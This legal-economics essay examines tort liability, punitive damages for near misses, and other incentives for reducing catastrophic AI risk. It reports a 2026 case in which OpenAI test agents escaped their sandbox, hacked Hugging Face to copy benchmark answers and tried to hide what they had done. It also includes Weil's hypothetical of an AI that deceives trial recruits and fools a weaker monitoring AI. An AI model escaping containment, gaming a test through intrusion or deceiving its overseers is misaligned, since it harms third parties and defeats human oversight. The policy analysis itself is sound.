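Limiting strict liability to abnormally dangerous abilities would avoid the medicine problem, but someone would have to define those abilities. A model that can attack a power network without supervision surely qualifies. A model that finds weaknesses in complicated software is a much less clear case, because defenders need that ability as much as attackers do. Ramakrishnan thinks courts could draw the line only by weighing risks against benefits, which they already do in negligence cases.

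Unlike product liability, negligence also covers models the developer has not sold, including those that are stolen or that escape during internal use. This matters for catastrophic risk because a company's most capable models may be unreleased.

Like Shavell, Ramakrishnan expects negligence to give a developer a better reason than strict liability does to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it. In one of the article's examples, a developer has $5 billion in assets and a model that could do $200 billion of damage. Basic precautions cost $10 million and lower the risk from 2% to 1%. Advanced ones cost $50 million and lower it to 0.5%, and comprehensive ones cost $200 million and lower it to 0.1%. Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic precautions, at a total expected cost to itself of $60 million. If a jury would excuse a developer that had taken the advanced precautions,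 negligence makes those worthwhile, as Ramakrishnan says. But the comprehensive ones are best for society, and if the jury required them, the developer would expect to save $140 million by taking only the basic ones and risking bankruptcy.

Weil raises a more fundamental objection, arguing that negligence cannot reach a developer that took every known precaution and then released a model with dangers nobody could predict or prevent. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model may itself be negligent, and cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Courts can therefore find a release negligent in itself. But the test is hard for plaintiffs to meet, because a model that benefits millions of people would seldom be too harmful for anyone to use.

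To make negligence easier to prove, Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine. Ordinarily, a victim must produce evidence of what the developer did wrong. Under the proposal, a jury could find for a victim who showed that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, without further evidence of carelessness. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful. Courts could define a malfunction as behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, or as behaviour that violates clear public expectations of safety. They could also ask whether the model had acted against its developer's specific intentions.

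The proposal has precedents in both product liability and negligence law, so courts could adopt it without waiting for a legislature. It would be particularly useful in AI cases because many of the people qualified to explain a developer's mistakes to a jury used to work at the leading companies, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to models. It would work best if a model had launched the worm on its own. If a criminal had asked for the worm, the model might only have followed instructions, and the victims would have to argue that its developer had intended it to refuse. Either way, the victims would still need to show which model was involved and that it caused their losses.

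### Why the most optimistic developer is a problem

Even if all these repairs succeeded, developers would still act on their own estimates of the risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare the result to the winner's curse in auctions. When bidders are unsure what an oil field is worth, the highest bid tends to come from whoever has overestimated its value most. Similarly, the developer most eager to release a dangerous model may be the one that has most underestimated the danger.

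Even when courts hold developers liable for all the damage they cause, a developer that underestimates the risk can still release a dangerous model. In an example with invented figures, five developers can each earn $150 million by releasing a similar model, which has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million, so none of them should release it. All five can afford to pay for the damage, and courts would make them do so in full. They estimate the risk at 1%, 1.6%, 2%, 2.4% and 3%, which averages to the correct 2%. Four hold back because they expect more than $150 million of damage, but the developer that estimates 1% expects only $100 million and releases its model.

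Doubling the damages would stop this developer, but not one that put the risk at 0.5%, and it would also deter some releases that are worth the risk. A developer could treat its rivals' caution as a warning, as an experienced bidder corrects for the winner's curse by bidding less, but it might just as easily see an opportunity to get ahead of them. The better remedy is a rule that requires every developer with a sufficiently powerful model to take particular precautions, however safe the developer believes the model to be. The RAND primer also recommends considering legislation, because tort law cannot easily correct a company whose idiosyncratic views lead it to dismiss a serious risk.

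Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law should have a subsidiary role. They would probably choose regulation over lawsuits for frontier AI if they had to pick one, but they would keep lawsuits as a stopgap until there is proper regulation and as a supplement afterwards. Courts can respond to a new danger without waiting for an agency to revise its rules, and companies may find it harder to influence judges in 50 states than a single regulator. Lawsuits also raise the cost of breaking a safety rule when inspectors are unlikely to notice the violation.

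Ramakrishnan has moved in the same direction. In 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared. In his 2026 article, he says that these abilities are now emerging and that rules enforced before harm occurs have become urgent.

### What liability's strongest advocate concedes

Weil (2024) wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI governance, but he lists its weaknesses in *The limits of liability*, beginning with safety research. If a company finds a reliable way to detect deception in AI models, the method will be hard to keep secret, and rivals can use it too. The discovery might prevent accidents across the industry, but liability rewards the company only for the accidents it avoids itself. Companies will therefore do less of this research than society needs. No change to tort law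 would fix that, so Weil suggests prizes, other public subsidies and philanthropy.

Another weakness of lawsuits is that they may not stop developers from racing each other. If the first company to build a much more capable system can expect to capture most of the market, developers have a reason to hurry regardless of who pays for accidents. Weil says only that liability may not fully correct this and proposes no remedy. Common rules would reduce the pressure to skip precautions, but they would not reduce the reward for being first.

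Some conduct contributes to a disaster too indirectly for a lawsuit to address. Suppose a leading developer publishes details of how it trained its model. Slower rivals catch up, the leaders respond by cutting corners, and one of them causes an accident. Weil thinks holding the first developer liable would be neither feasible nor appropriate. A legislature could restrict what companies publish about training, but that could also do harm, because the same details may help outside researchers make models safer.

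American judgments are often hard to enforce against foreign developers. A Chinese company whose model helped to build the worm would be liable in principle, but the victims would struggle to collect if it had few assets in the United States. This could soon matter a great deal. Ramakrishnan cites an April 2026 prediction by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that openly available Chinese models would match the hacking ability of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half. Strong liability at home might also push development abroad. Weil proposes a treaty under which countries would enforce each other's judgments. Domestic regulation has a similar weakness, because an agency can bar a foreign company from selling its services but can't easily stop people from downloading a model.

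Governments are even harder to influence through liability. Many are immune from lawsuits by default. A legislature can waive that immunity, but Weil doubts that this would change much, because officials do not pay damages themselves and worry more about politics than about the treasury's losses. Liability would therefore be much less effective if a government took over the leading AI companies. For government use of AI, Weil instead points to proposals for law-following AI, meaning systems designed to obey the law even when the person giving the orders does not.

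Liability also struggles with harms so large that no court could enforce an award. Weil believes that punitive damages can still deter these harms, provided that smaller accidents of the same kind happen first and courts can punish those. An AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to cause a catastrophe would give courts no earlier accidents to punish.

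## Making developers pay for near misses

Courts cannot collect damages after an uninsurable catastrophe, so Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of one when the same AI system causes a smaller harm that someone can sue over. They would pay for that risk only if the way the smaller harm happened suggests that it could easily have been much worse. AI risk researchers call such a harm a near miss or a warning shot.

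### From a clinical trial to a $2 billion award

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky new drug. When the system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, it deceives and pressures people into taking part instead of reporting the problem. It hides this from the staff and fools a weaker AI system meant to monitor it. The drug makes the participants seriously ill, and they sue.

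The court first awards $10 million in compensation, or $100,000 for each of the 100 participants harmed. The jury then estimates the chance that deploying this system would lead to a catastrophe too large for anyone to compensate. In Weil's example, the jury settles on a 0.2% chance and an average harm of $1 trillion, so the expected loss is $2 billion. Split among the participants, that is $20 million each in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. The developer then has reason to spend $500 million on a precaution that would halve the risk of catastrophe, because a jury that recognised the improvement would award $1 billion less.

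The jury has to judge the risk the developer should have seen before deployment, not the risk in hindsight, which is zero because no catastrophe occurred. How the system failed is evidence of that earlier risk, because a system that deceives its overseers to fill a clinical trial might also deceive them in pursuit of a larger goal. Weil told AXRP that a developer might owe much less if it could show good grounds for believing that the system had no goals beyond the trial. He also suggested that courts set punitive damages by starting from a low estimate of how much harm is insurable. A developer that could show it had $100 billion of insurance would then face punitive damages only for the risk of harms above that amount.

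*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a general formula for a plaintiff's share:

*S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)*

*N* is the expected uninsurable harm, here $2 billion. *CP* is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and *CT* is all the compensable harm the developer's conduct could have been expected to cause. The last fraction adjusts for how closely the plaintiff's injury is related to the catastrophic risk. If that fraction is one, each participant's share is $2 billion × ($100,000 / $10 million), or $20 million.

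This matches Weil's example only if the participants' injuries were certain from the start. If there was a 10% chance that the trial would go wrong, the expected compensable harm was $1 million, and each participant would receive $200 million under the formula. The developer would then have a 10% chance of owing $20 billion in total, so its expected payment would still be $2 billion. If the chance was 1%, the total would be $200 billion, which few developers could pay. A developer with $50 billion could pay in full only if the chance of a near miss was at least 4%. The scheme therefore works only if near misses are fairly common, because otherwise the punitive award is as uncollectable as the award it was meant to replace.

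### Fixing the system or hiding the symptom

The developer in the example could find out why its system deceives people and retrain it, or it could hire someone to phone every recruit and confirm that they had agreed to take part. The calls would be much cheaper and would prevent this particular lawsuit, but the system would be as deceptive as before. Weil acknowledges that companies may eliminate warning shots without doing much to reduce the catastrophic risk.

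To guard against this, Weil would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller harm also reduce the uninsurable risk. The formula expresses this extent as an elasticity. If measures that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the uninsurable risk by only a tenth, it is 0.2. *EP* is the elasticity for the plaintiff's injury, and *EA* is the average for all the compensable harms.

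Suppose the same system also misreads dosage charts, causing $100,000 of harm to each of another 100 people, and that fixing this does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. The elasticity is one for the deception, zero for the dosage errors and 0.5 on average. Each deceived participant receives $20 million in punitive damages, while the dosage victims receive only compensation. Without the adjustment, each of the 200 victims would receive $10 million in punitive damages, and the developer would have as much reason to fix the dosage errors as to stop the deception.

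The condition helps a developer choose between problems, but it does not fully remove the temptation to hide them. If telephone calls are the cheapest way to protect the recruits, the elasticity for their injuries is low. Under Weil's verbal rule, the recruits would then receive little in punitive damages, and nobody would charge the developer for the catastrophic risk. Weil's formula, however, only compares each injury with the average. If every small harm had an equally superficial remedy, the developer would still owe the full $2 billion and would pay for all the superficial remedies to avoid it. In both versions, the scheme improves safety only if some small harms are hard to prevent without making the system itself safer. How much ordinary liability reduces catastrophic risk without punitive damages also depends on whether such harms exist.

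### Malice, ratios and windfalls

Under current law, most of these claims would fail before a court considered elasticity, because punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and a developer can take a 0.2% risk of catastrophe while following all of its industry's normal practices. Weil thinks the malice or recklessness requirement is a mistake. In his view, punitive damages are mainly for cases where compensation alone deters too little, which can happen without outrageous conduct.

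Shavell and another economist, A. Mitchell Polinsky, made a similar argument long ago about defendants who often escape being sued, and courts did not adopt it. Weil admitted to AXRP that judges are unlikely to accept the argument from him after rejecting it from two more prestigious scholars. Many lawyers see punitive damages as a way for society to express disapproval, and they think it wrong to punish a company that was merely careless or, under strict liability, not careless at all. A state legislature could abolish the requirement for AI cases. Weil prefers legislation anyway, because developers would know the rule years before the first trial.

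The Constitution is a harder obstacle, because a statute cannot override it. In the clinical-trial example, punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. At nine times, the participants could collect $90 million in punitive damages, or 4.5% of the expected catastrophic loss.

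Weil replies that some precedents support much higher multiples. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), for instance, the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court explained that it had meant potential harm to the plaintiff, and nearly all of the $1 trillion in Weil's example would fall on people outside the lawsuit. Weil hopes that a clear statute would satisfy the Court's concern that defendants should have fair warning of what they might owe. That may help with the ratio, but it does not obviously resolve the *Philip Morris* problem of counting harm to people other than the plaintiff. A legislature might have more success with a penalty payable to the government, which would face its own constitutional limits and look more like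 regulation than tort law.

Awarding $20 million for a $100,000 injury could also tempt people to get hurt on purpose, or to present an ordinary accident as a near catastrophe. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* suggests diverting part of the punitive damages to a fund for AI safety. This would reduce the temptation without reducing what the developer pays, but victims would need to keep enough to make suing worthwhile.

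### Asking a jury for a very small number

The award depends heavily on the size of the risk, which nobody knows how to measure. In the clinical-trial case, the punitive damages would fall to $200 million if the jury estimated the risk at 0.02% and rise to $20 billion if it estimated 2%. Experts' estimates of AI risk differ by more than this factor of 100.

Weil first replies that juries only need to be right on average, because companies base their decisions on what they expect to pay. Jurors already put figures on pain and suffering after hearing rival experts, and catastrophic risk would be another difficult estimate. But being right on average is not enough when an award can exceed what the developer has. Suppose the correct award is $8 billion, and a jury is equally likely to award nothing or $16 billion against a developer with $10 billion. Bankruptcy limits what the developer pays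 on the larger award to $10 billion, so it expects to pay $5 billion rather than $8 billion.

He is more convincing when he says that regulators face the same difficulty. They also need some idea of how large the risk is before a system has failed, and they have to know which precautions would help. Still, a regulator can often manage with a rougher estimate than a jury can. A precaution that costs $10 million and halves the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe is worth requiring whether that risk is 0.02% or 2%, even though a jury's award would be a hundred times larger at 2%.

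The economist Robin Hanson has suggested leaving juries less discretion. They would check a list of danger signs, such as whether the system was improving itself, and damages would grow steeply with the number of signs present. Weil objects that many of the signs are matters of degree, so jurors would still need to use their judgement, and that the number of signs would track the actual risk only loosely. Weil's own formula is based on the risk itself, but its inputs are very hard to estimate. He has asked technical researchers to work on estimating them, and a legislature could write a better formula into law if someone found one.

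Cristian Trout, who would rather charge developers for catastrophic risk through insurance, objects that near-miss cases are too noisy a signal. The first verdict might take years, and the award would depend on the lawyers' skill and the jury's mood as well as the system's danger. A developer would struggle to learn from one such verdict which risk to reduce next. Weil can answer that a noisy charge is better than none, and that companies respond to the awards they expect even if nobody ever wins one. But he accepts that several cases would work better than one, and Trout's criticism seems right while there are few.

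Some catastrophes might come without any near misses, but Weil expects many dangerous systems to reveal themselves. Some will be too weak to succeed at what they attempt, and others will pursue a narrow goal without caring if they are eventually caught. A system with larger ambitions may have to act before it can succeed, because further training could change its goals. Even if one system gives no warning, a slightly different one might. These arguments are reasonable for AI systems that misbehave by themselves, but weaker for a model that gives a terrorist the last step towards a pathogen, where there may be no smaller harm for anyone to sue over. Weil concedes that if companies can be confident that a certain kind of near miss won't happen, liability will deter the corresponding catastrophe too little and other policies will be needed.

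### Why Weil would put liability first

Weil would make liability the main policy and use others to fill its gaps, the reverse of what van der Merwe and colleagues prefer. The usual economic remedy for an externality is a tax. A carbon tax makes sense because every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular car. With AI, two models of the same size may carry very different risks, so a tax on size would penalise careful and careless developers alike. Unlike a flood victim, someone injured by an AI system can often identify which system caused the injury, though this is much less likely when anyone can download the model.

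Liability can also work when people disagree about how dangerous AI is. Weil (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that lawmakers cannot sensibly decide how costly a safety rule should be until they agree on the risk, whereas liability adjusts to the harm that occurs. If the optimists are right, AI systems will injure few people and developers will pay little. This is a strong argument for leaving ordinary harms to the courts, but it is weaker for near misses, because punitive damages would require a jury to settle the disagreement that the legislature could not.

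Weil begins the case for strict liability by arguing that courts in negligence trials overlook some of the choices that create risk. If someone driving an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a lighter car would have done. In an AI case, Weil expects courts to ask whether the developer used established safety practices, but not whether it should have built that kind of system at all. Under strict liability, the developer would have to weigh that question itself and might decide to wait six months for better tools.

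Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to the abnormally dangerous activities that already carry strict liability, and Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* makes a similar case. SB 358, a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, is narrower. Under the bill, if a user asks an AI agent to start a profitable business and it steals strangers' identities instead, the developer would be liable as long as neither the user nor anyone who had modified the system intended or could have foreseen the theft.

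One objection to such liability is that developers capture only part of the good their models do. Weil answers that governments should reward that good directly, with grants, prizes and tax credits, and stop subsidising it by excusing harm. This is simpler in principle, and Congress already spends billions of dollars on such subsidies. But a government would have to identify every useful thing a model does, including answering medical questions, and it is unlikely to pay for most of them.

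Geistfeld (2026) raises a different problem in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*. Strict liability might make AI safer than negligence does and still leave the people it protects worse off, if insuring against injury became much more expensive. This objection is serious for common, modest injuries but weaker for a catastrophe, where the gain in safety could be enormous and insurance would not cover the full loss anyway.

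Weil also argues that a fully liable company would follow any clearly worthwhile safety rule without being ordered to. This depends on the company being able to pay damages and judging the risk correctly. He proposes punitive damages for near misses to address the limit on what a company can pay, and compulsory insurance to address misjudged risk, since an insurer would be more cautious. If legislatures adopt strict liability without either measure, his argument applies much better to ordinary harms than to catastrophic ones.

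### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Booth (2026) notes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that many people called it a warning shot. The immediate damage was limited, but similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

OpenAI (2026) published its own account on 21 July and added to it over the following days. The company was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release. To find out the most they could do, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking requests and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity. The test environment had no direct internet connection,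 and the models could install software packages only through an intermediary program.

The AI agents found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in that program, then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, so they broke into its servers with stolen credentials and other unknown flaws, and copied the answers from its database. OpenAI concluded that they were trying to score well on the test and had no wider aim. According to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, reports by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research counted about 700 agents, which also tried to hide what they had done.

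Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and reported it to the police before it knew OpenAI's models were responsible. The intrusion compromised some of its internal data and credentials. Paubox's *OpenAI says its AI agent drove Hugging Face breach* reports that Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the models, datasets or software it publishes. OpenAI says its models also used publicly exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read what was in the other two.

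Hugging Face had the clearest claim, but its prospects in court are uncertain. It would have had little trouble proving causation, because OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. But its losses were probably mostly staff time and investigation costs, which courts may regard as purely economic and therefore harder to recover in negligence. Ramakrishnan has proposed extending negligence to economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer, and this break-in fits that description very closely. For now, California's computer-access statute looks more promising. It lets a computer's owner recover losses, including the cost of checking for damage, but only if someone accessed the computer knowingly. The main federal hacking law also requires intent, and Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out that no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging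 Face.

The company never tested any of these claims. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he did not want to sue and asked OpenAI to provide $100 million of computing power for work on cyber defences. Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, read his comments as a hint that Hugging Face was too small to fight a frontier developer in court. Delangue also called OpenAI a good partner. A company in Hugging Face's position has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI, and it can decide whether to sue without considering the public's interest in deterrence.

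The lawsuit that did follow came from a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST is suing under the computer-access statute and California's Unfair Competition Law, and says the incident forced it to divert staff and money from its usual work. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. LASST wants an order that forbids OpenAI from knowingly causing unauthorised access to other people's computers. The same week, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. By November, other nonprofits had sued five companies to freeze the development of AI that could escape human control (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*).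 These plaintiffs are asking judges to restrict future conduct, much as a regulator would, and a court has no need to calculate punitive damages when it issues an injunction.

If Hugging Face had sued, existing law would have allowed punitive damages only if OpenAI's conduct was bad enough. There is some evidence that it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided the test did not need to stop. A blog post, *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, adds that OpenAI had co-written a paper predicting this behaviour. However, the company had isolated the test and did not know about the flaw that let the models out. California also generally holds a corporation liable for punitive damages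 only if an officer, director or managing agent was responsible, and a decision by on-call staff would probably not qualify.

Weil's scheme would avoid the argument about recklessness, but the jury would have very little to guide it on the amount. Suppose Hugging Face had proved $5 million in losses, an invented figure, and that a break-in was almost certain once the test began. If the jury thought the test had carried a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, punitive damages would be $1 million, less than the compensation. At one in 10,000, they would be $100 million, the value of the computing power Delangue requested. At 0.2%, the figure from the clinical-trial example, they would be $2 billion. If the break-in had only a one-in-ten chance, each award would be ten times larger. An expert could defend any of these estimates, but the prospect of even $100 million would have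 given Hugging Face a much better reason to sue.

The elasticity would be no easier to agree on. Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that some security researchers blame a badly configured test environment. If they are right, better isolation would be the cheapest way to prevent another break-in, and it would also reduce the chance that a more dangerous model escapes from a test. But it would not change the models' tendency to hack third parties to improve a test score, which could matter more once such models work outside the laboratory. A jury would have to decide which of these possible catastrophes to charge the developer for.

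OpenAI tightened its controls without waiting for a verdict, even though this slowed its research, and cut off its own researchers' access to the prototype. Despite these changes, its agents escaped from a secure test environment again in September. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company had paused training for the second time.

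## When safety work done for consumer harms also reduces catastrophic risk

Unless a legislature adopts something like Weil's punitive damages for near misses, developers will mostly pay for harm they actually cause, nearly all of which will be ordinary. Paying for ordinary harm could still make a catastrophe less likely. A developer that trains its agent to ask before spending a user's money may end up with an agent that also asks before entering a stranger's server. The size of this carry-over, the reduction in catastrophic risk from work done to prevent ordinary harm, depends on what a company does to avoid lawsuits. General safety work lowers both kinds of risk, but ordinary lawsuits give a company no reason to fund targeted work that lowers only catastrophic risk.

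### How much control to give the AI

Chen and Hua model this problem in *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (2024; later version in the *Economic Journal*, 2026). A firm sells a partly autonomous product, such as a self-driving car, that can injure third parties. A mistake by either the AI or the user can cause an ordinary accident. The AI also creates a small risk of harm so large that full liability for it is impractical. The firm decides how much to spend on making the AI safer and how much control to give the AI rather than the user. The law sets what the firm pays for an ordinary loss, and the payment need not equal the loss.

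A firm that pays for ordinary harm but not for catastrophic harm tends to give its AI too much control. Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer could let its agent work on corporate networks without human approval of each step. This would add $500 million a year in profit, $400 million in expected ordinary harm and $1 billion in expected catastrophic harm, so society would lose $900 million. The developer would pay only for the ordinary harm, gain $100 million and go ahead. If courts charged it 1.5 times the ordinary harm, it would owe $600 million, more than its added profit, so it would keep the human approvals.

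Chen and Hua find that charging a firm more than the actual harm its AI causes can benefit society even if it reduces safety research. A higher charge makes each prevented accident more valuable to the firm, but it also leads the firm to leave more decisions to users, so the AI causes fewer accidents for research to prevent. If the second effect is larger, research falls. Society can still be better off because the AI has fewer opportunities to cause a catastrophe.

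A single liability rule can sometimes lead a developer to make the right choices about both autonomy and research. This requires what Hua (2024), in a seminar summary of the model, calls "balanced" research. In the simplest case, everything the developer does changes ordinary and catastrophic risk in the same proportion. The agent above adds $2.50 of catastrophic harm for every dollar of ordinary harm. If that ratio held for all the developer's choices, charging the developer $3.50 for each dollar of ordinary harm would make it act as though it were paying for both, without any court ever awarding damages for a catastrophe.

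Hua adds that the best level of liability for an AI's mistake differs from the best level for a user's mistake, even if the losses are identical. This is plausibly because only the AI brings the extreme risk. If the firm owed the same damages for both mistakes, it would ignore that risk when shifting tasks from the user to the AI.

Safety research aimed only at catastrophic risk does not change ordinary consumer losses, so no charge on those losses can reward a firm for doing it. Chen and Hua conclude that liability cannot be fully efficient in this case and that regulation limiting the extreme risk can do better.

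Setting the charge at 3.5 would require knowing the ratio of catastrophic to ordinary harm, which is as hard to estimate as the risks Weil would ask a jury to assess. American courts would probably treat the extra $2.50 as punitive damages, so plaintiffs would have to prove malice or recklessness, but the award would be well within the Supreme Court's nine-to-one guideline.

### How a cheap patch displaces research

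Suppose a developer's models cause expected ordinary harm of $2 billion a year and expected catastrophic harm of $5 billion, and the developer pays for all the ordinary harm. A general research programme costs $300 million and cuts both by 20%. The developer funds it because it saves $400 million in liability, and expected catastrophic harm falls by $1 billion as a by-product. However, companies can often find cheaper ways to avoid lawsuits than general research.

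Now suppose the developer can also buy a $100 million patch, perhaps a filter for the most common complaints, that cuts ordinary harm by 30% but does not reduce catastrophic harm. The developer buys the patch first because it saves more per dollar. That leaves $1.4 billion of ordinary harm, of which the general programme would save $280 million. This is less than the programme costs, so the developer drops it.

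| What the developer buys ($ millions) | Cost of safety work | Ordinary harm | Catastrophic harm | Developer's total if it pays for ordinary harm once | Developer's total at 1.5 times | Total social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| General programme | 300 | 1,600 | 4,000 | 1,900 | 2,700 | 5,900 |
| Patch | 100 | 1,400 | 5,000 | 1,500 | 2,200 | 6,500 |
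| Patch and general programme | 400 | 1,120 | 4,000 | 1,520 | 2,080 | 5,520 |
| Both, plus targeted programme | 450 | 1,120 | 2,400 | 1,570 | 2,130 | 3,970 |

Dropping the general programme saves the developer $20 million but raises the total social cost by $980 million. If the developer is charged 1.5 times the ordinary harm, it keeps the programme, which then saves it $420 million in liability. Any multiplier above about 1.07 would be enough. But if the patch prevented 90% of ordinary harm, the general programme would save only $40 million, and the multiplier would have to exceed 7.5. A charge that high would also distort other decisions. The developer would be willing to spend up to $7.50 on a filter that prevented one dollar of ordinary harm and nothing else, or it might withdraw a useful product.

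The targeted programme in the last row costs $50 million and cuts catastrophic harm by 40%. It is easily the best value for society, but it adds $50 million to the developer's costs whatever the multiplier.

Carry-over also shrinks if ordinary lawsuits work badly. A developer that pays for only half the ordinary harm would save $200 million from the general programme and would not buy it even if there were no patch. Doubling the damages would only return the developer to the position in the table. Making it easier for people with ordinary injuries to sue therefore also helps somewhat to reduce catastrophic risk.

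It also matters whether the developer or the user is liable. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models a professional, such as a lawyer or an architect, who can check an AI's advice at some cost. The developer can make the AI more accurate, but users cannot see how much it has invested in accuracy. In the model, the developer has a reason to invest only if it is liable, while making the user liable gives the user the right incentive to check. User liability is better only if checking is critical and the user would not otherwise do it.

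De Chiara and colleagues find that better human checking can make the AI itself less accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI's information is unreliable in 20% of cases and it then guesses, so 10% of its advice is wrong. Halving the unreliable cases prevents five mistakes in every hundred answers. But if the user already catches half the unreliable cases, the same improvement prevents only 2.5, so the developer has less reason to pay for it. A lawyer who checks the AI's advice carefully protects the client, as a patch would, but the AI remains just as unreliable when it works elsewhere without supervision. The study does not consider catastrophes, but its result favours making developers liable if consumer safety work is also meant to reduce catastrophic risk.

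Customers, like courts, can push developers to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build products on a developer's AI model. These companies pay more for a safer model because accidents cost them money, and competition among them generally raises the developer's spending on safety. The paper's analysis omits catastrophic risks. Like a developer facing lawsuits, these customers would accept a patch that prevents those accidents. The paper also considers subsidies, which increase safety investment at public expense. A government could reserve subsidies for general or targeted safety work, but it cannot reserve customers' payments in this way.

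Patches can also make the record of ordinary accidents misleading. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that rare, severe risks could come to dominate the expected losses from AI agents if companies make little effort to control them. In the table, the patch raises catastrophic harm's share of all expected harm from 71% to 78%. The developer would face fewer lawsuits and look safer, although the chance of a catastrophe had not changed.

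### Which real safety work is general

Of the safety work done for consumer harms, work on reliability is probably the most likely to reduce catastrophic risk too. An agent that buys eggs without permission and one that shuts down a hospital's computers without permission may have the same fault, and training agents to stay within their instructions could reduce both risks. But users and companies give more freedom to an agent that seldom fails, and the resulting excessive autonomy can undo some of the safety gain. A more reliable model is also more useful to criminals.

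Only some of the honesty work done to prevent consumer harms can also reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that fears lawsuits over invented court cases can connect its model to a legal database and check every citation automatically. That would protect lawyers, but it would not make an agent report that it had broken into another company's server. Training a model to report its own mistakes and uncertainty could help with both problems, and would matter a great deal in any catastrophe that involved a system deceiving its supervisors.

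Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. It could help explain why a chatbot encourages a delusion and could also reveal that a model is concealing a dangerous aim, so in principle it could help with both consumer harms and catastrophic risk. But a company can usually find and fix ordinary failures more cheaply by testing what the model does, so interpretability looks much like the $300 million programme that the patch displaces.

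A company that monitors misuse needs people and software to spot suspicious accounts, link them to one another and suspend them. The same team can pursue both fraudsters and criminals who want to build a computer worm. Its detectors are more specialised, because one trained on romance scams will not flag a request about pathogens. Ordinary liability may therefore lead a company to fund the team but not the detectors that matter most for catastrophic risk.

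Biological safeguards are almost entirely targeted at catastrophic risk. There is usually no smaller injury to sue over before someone releases a pathogen, and the safeguards can annoy paying customers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) tested filters that Anthropic had trained to block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. In automated tests, the filters cut the success rate of attempts to get around the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, but they increased the computing cost of running the model by about 24%. A company might accept that cost out of conscience, concern for its reputation or fear of regulation, but the filters would save it almost nothing in ordinary damages.

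Protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, also has a commercial purpose. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its safeguards, and a rival who copies them avoids large development costs. Developers therefore have good reason to keep out commercial spies, but less reason to pay for defences against a foreign intelligence service or a terrorist group, whose theft might take few customers from them. Ordinary lawsuits do little to strengthen developers' incentives to guard against either kind of theft.

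### Experiments on whether behaviour spreads

This classification partly assumes that a model trained to behave well in one setting will behave well in others. The best evidence that behaviour spreads in this way comes from experiments that taught models to behave badly. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in Nature in January 2026, Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. When the retrained model was asked a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to humans, compared with none from the original model.

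The wider misbehaviour depended on the apparent reason for the flawed code, and did not occur when the training requests explained that the user needed insecure code for a security class. The model trained without that explanation had evidently learnt more than how to write insecure code.

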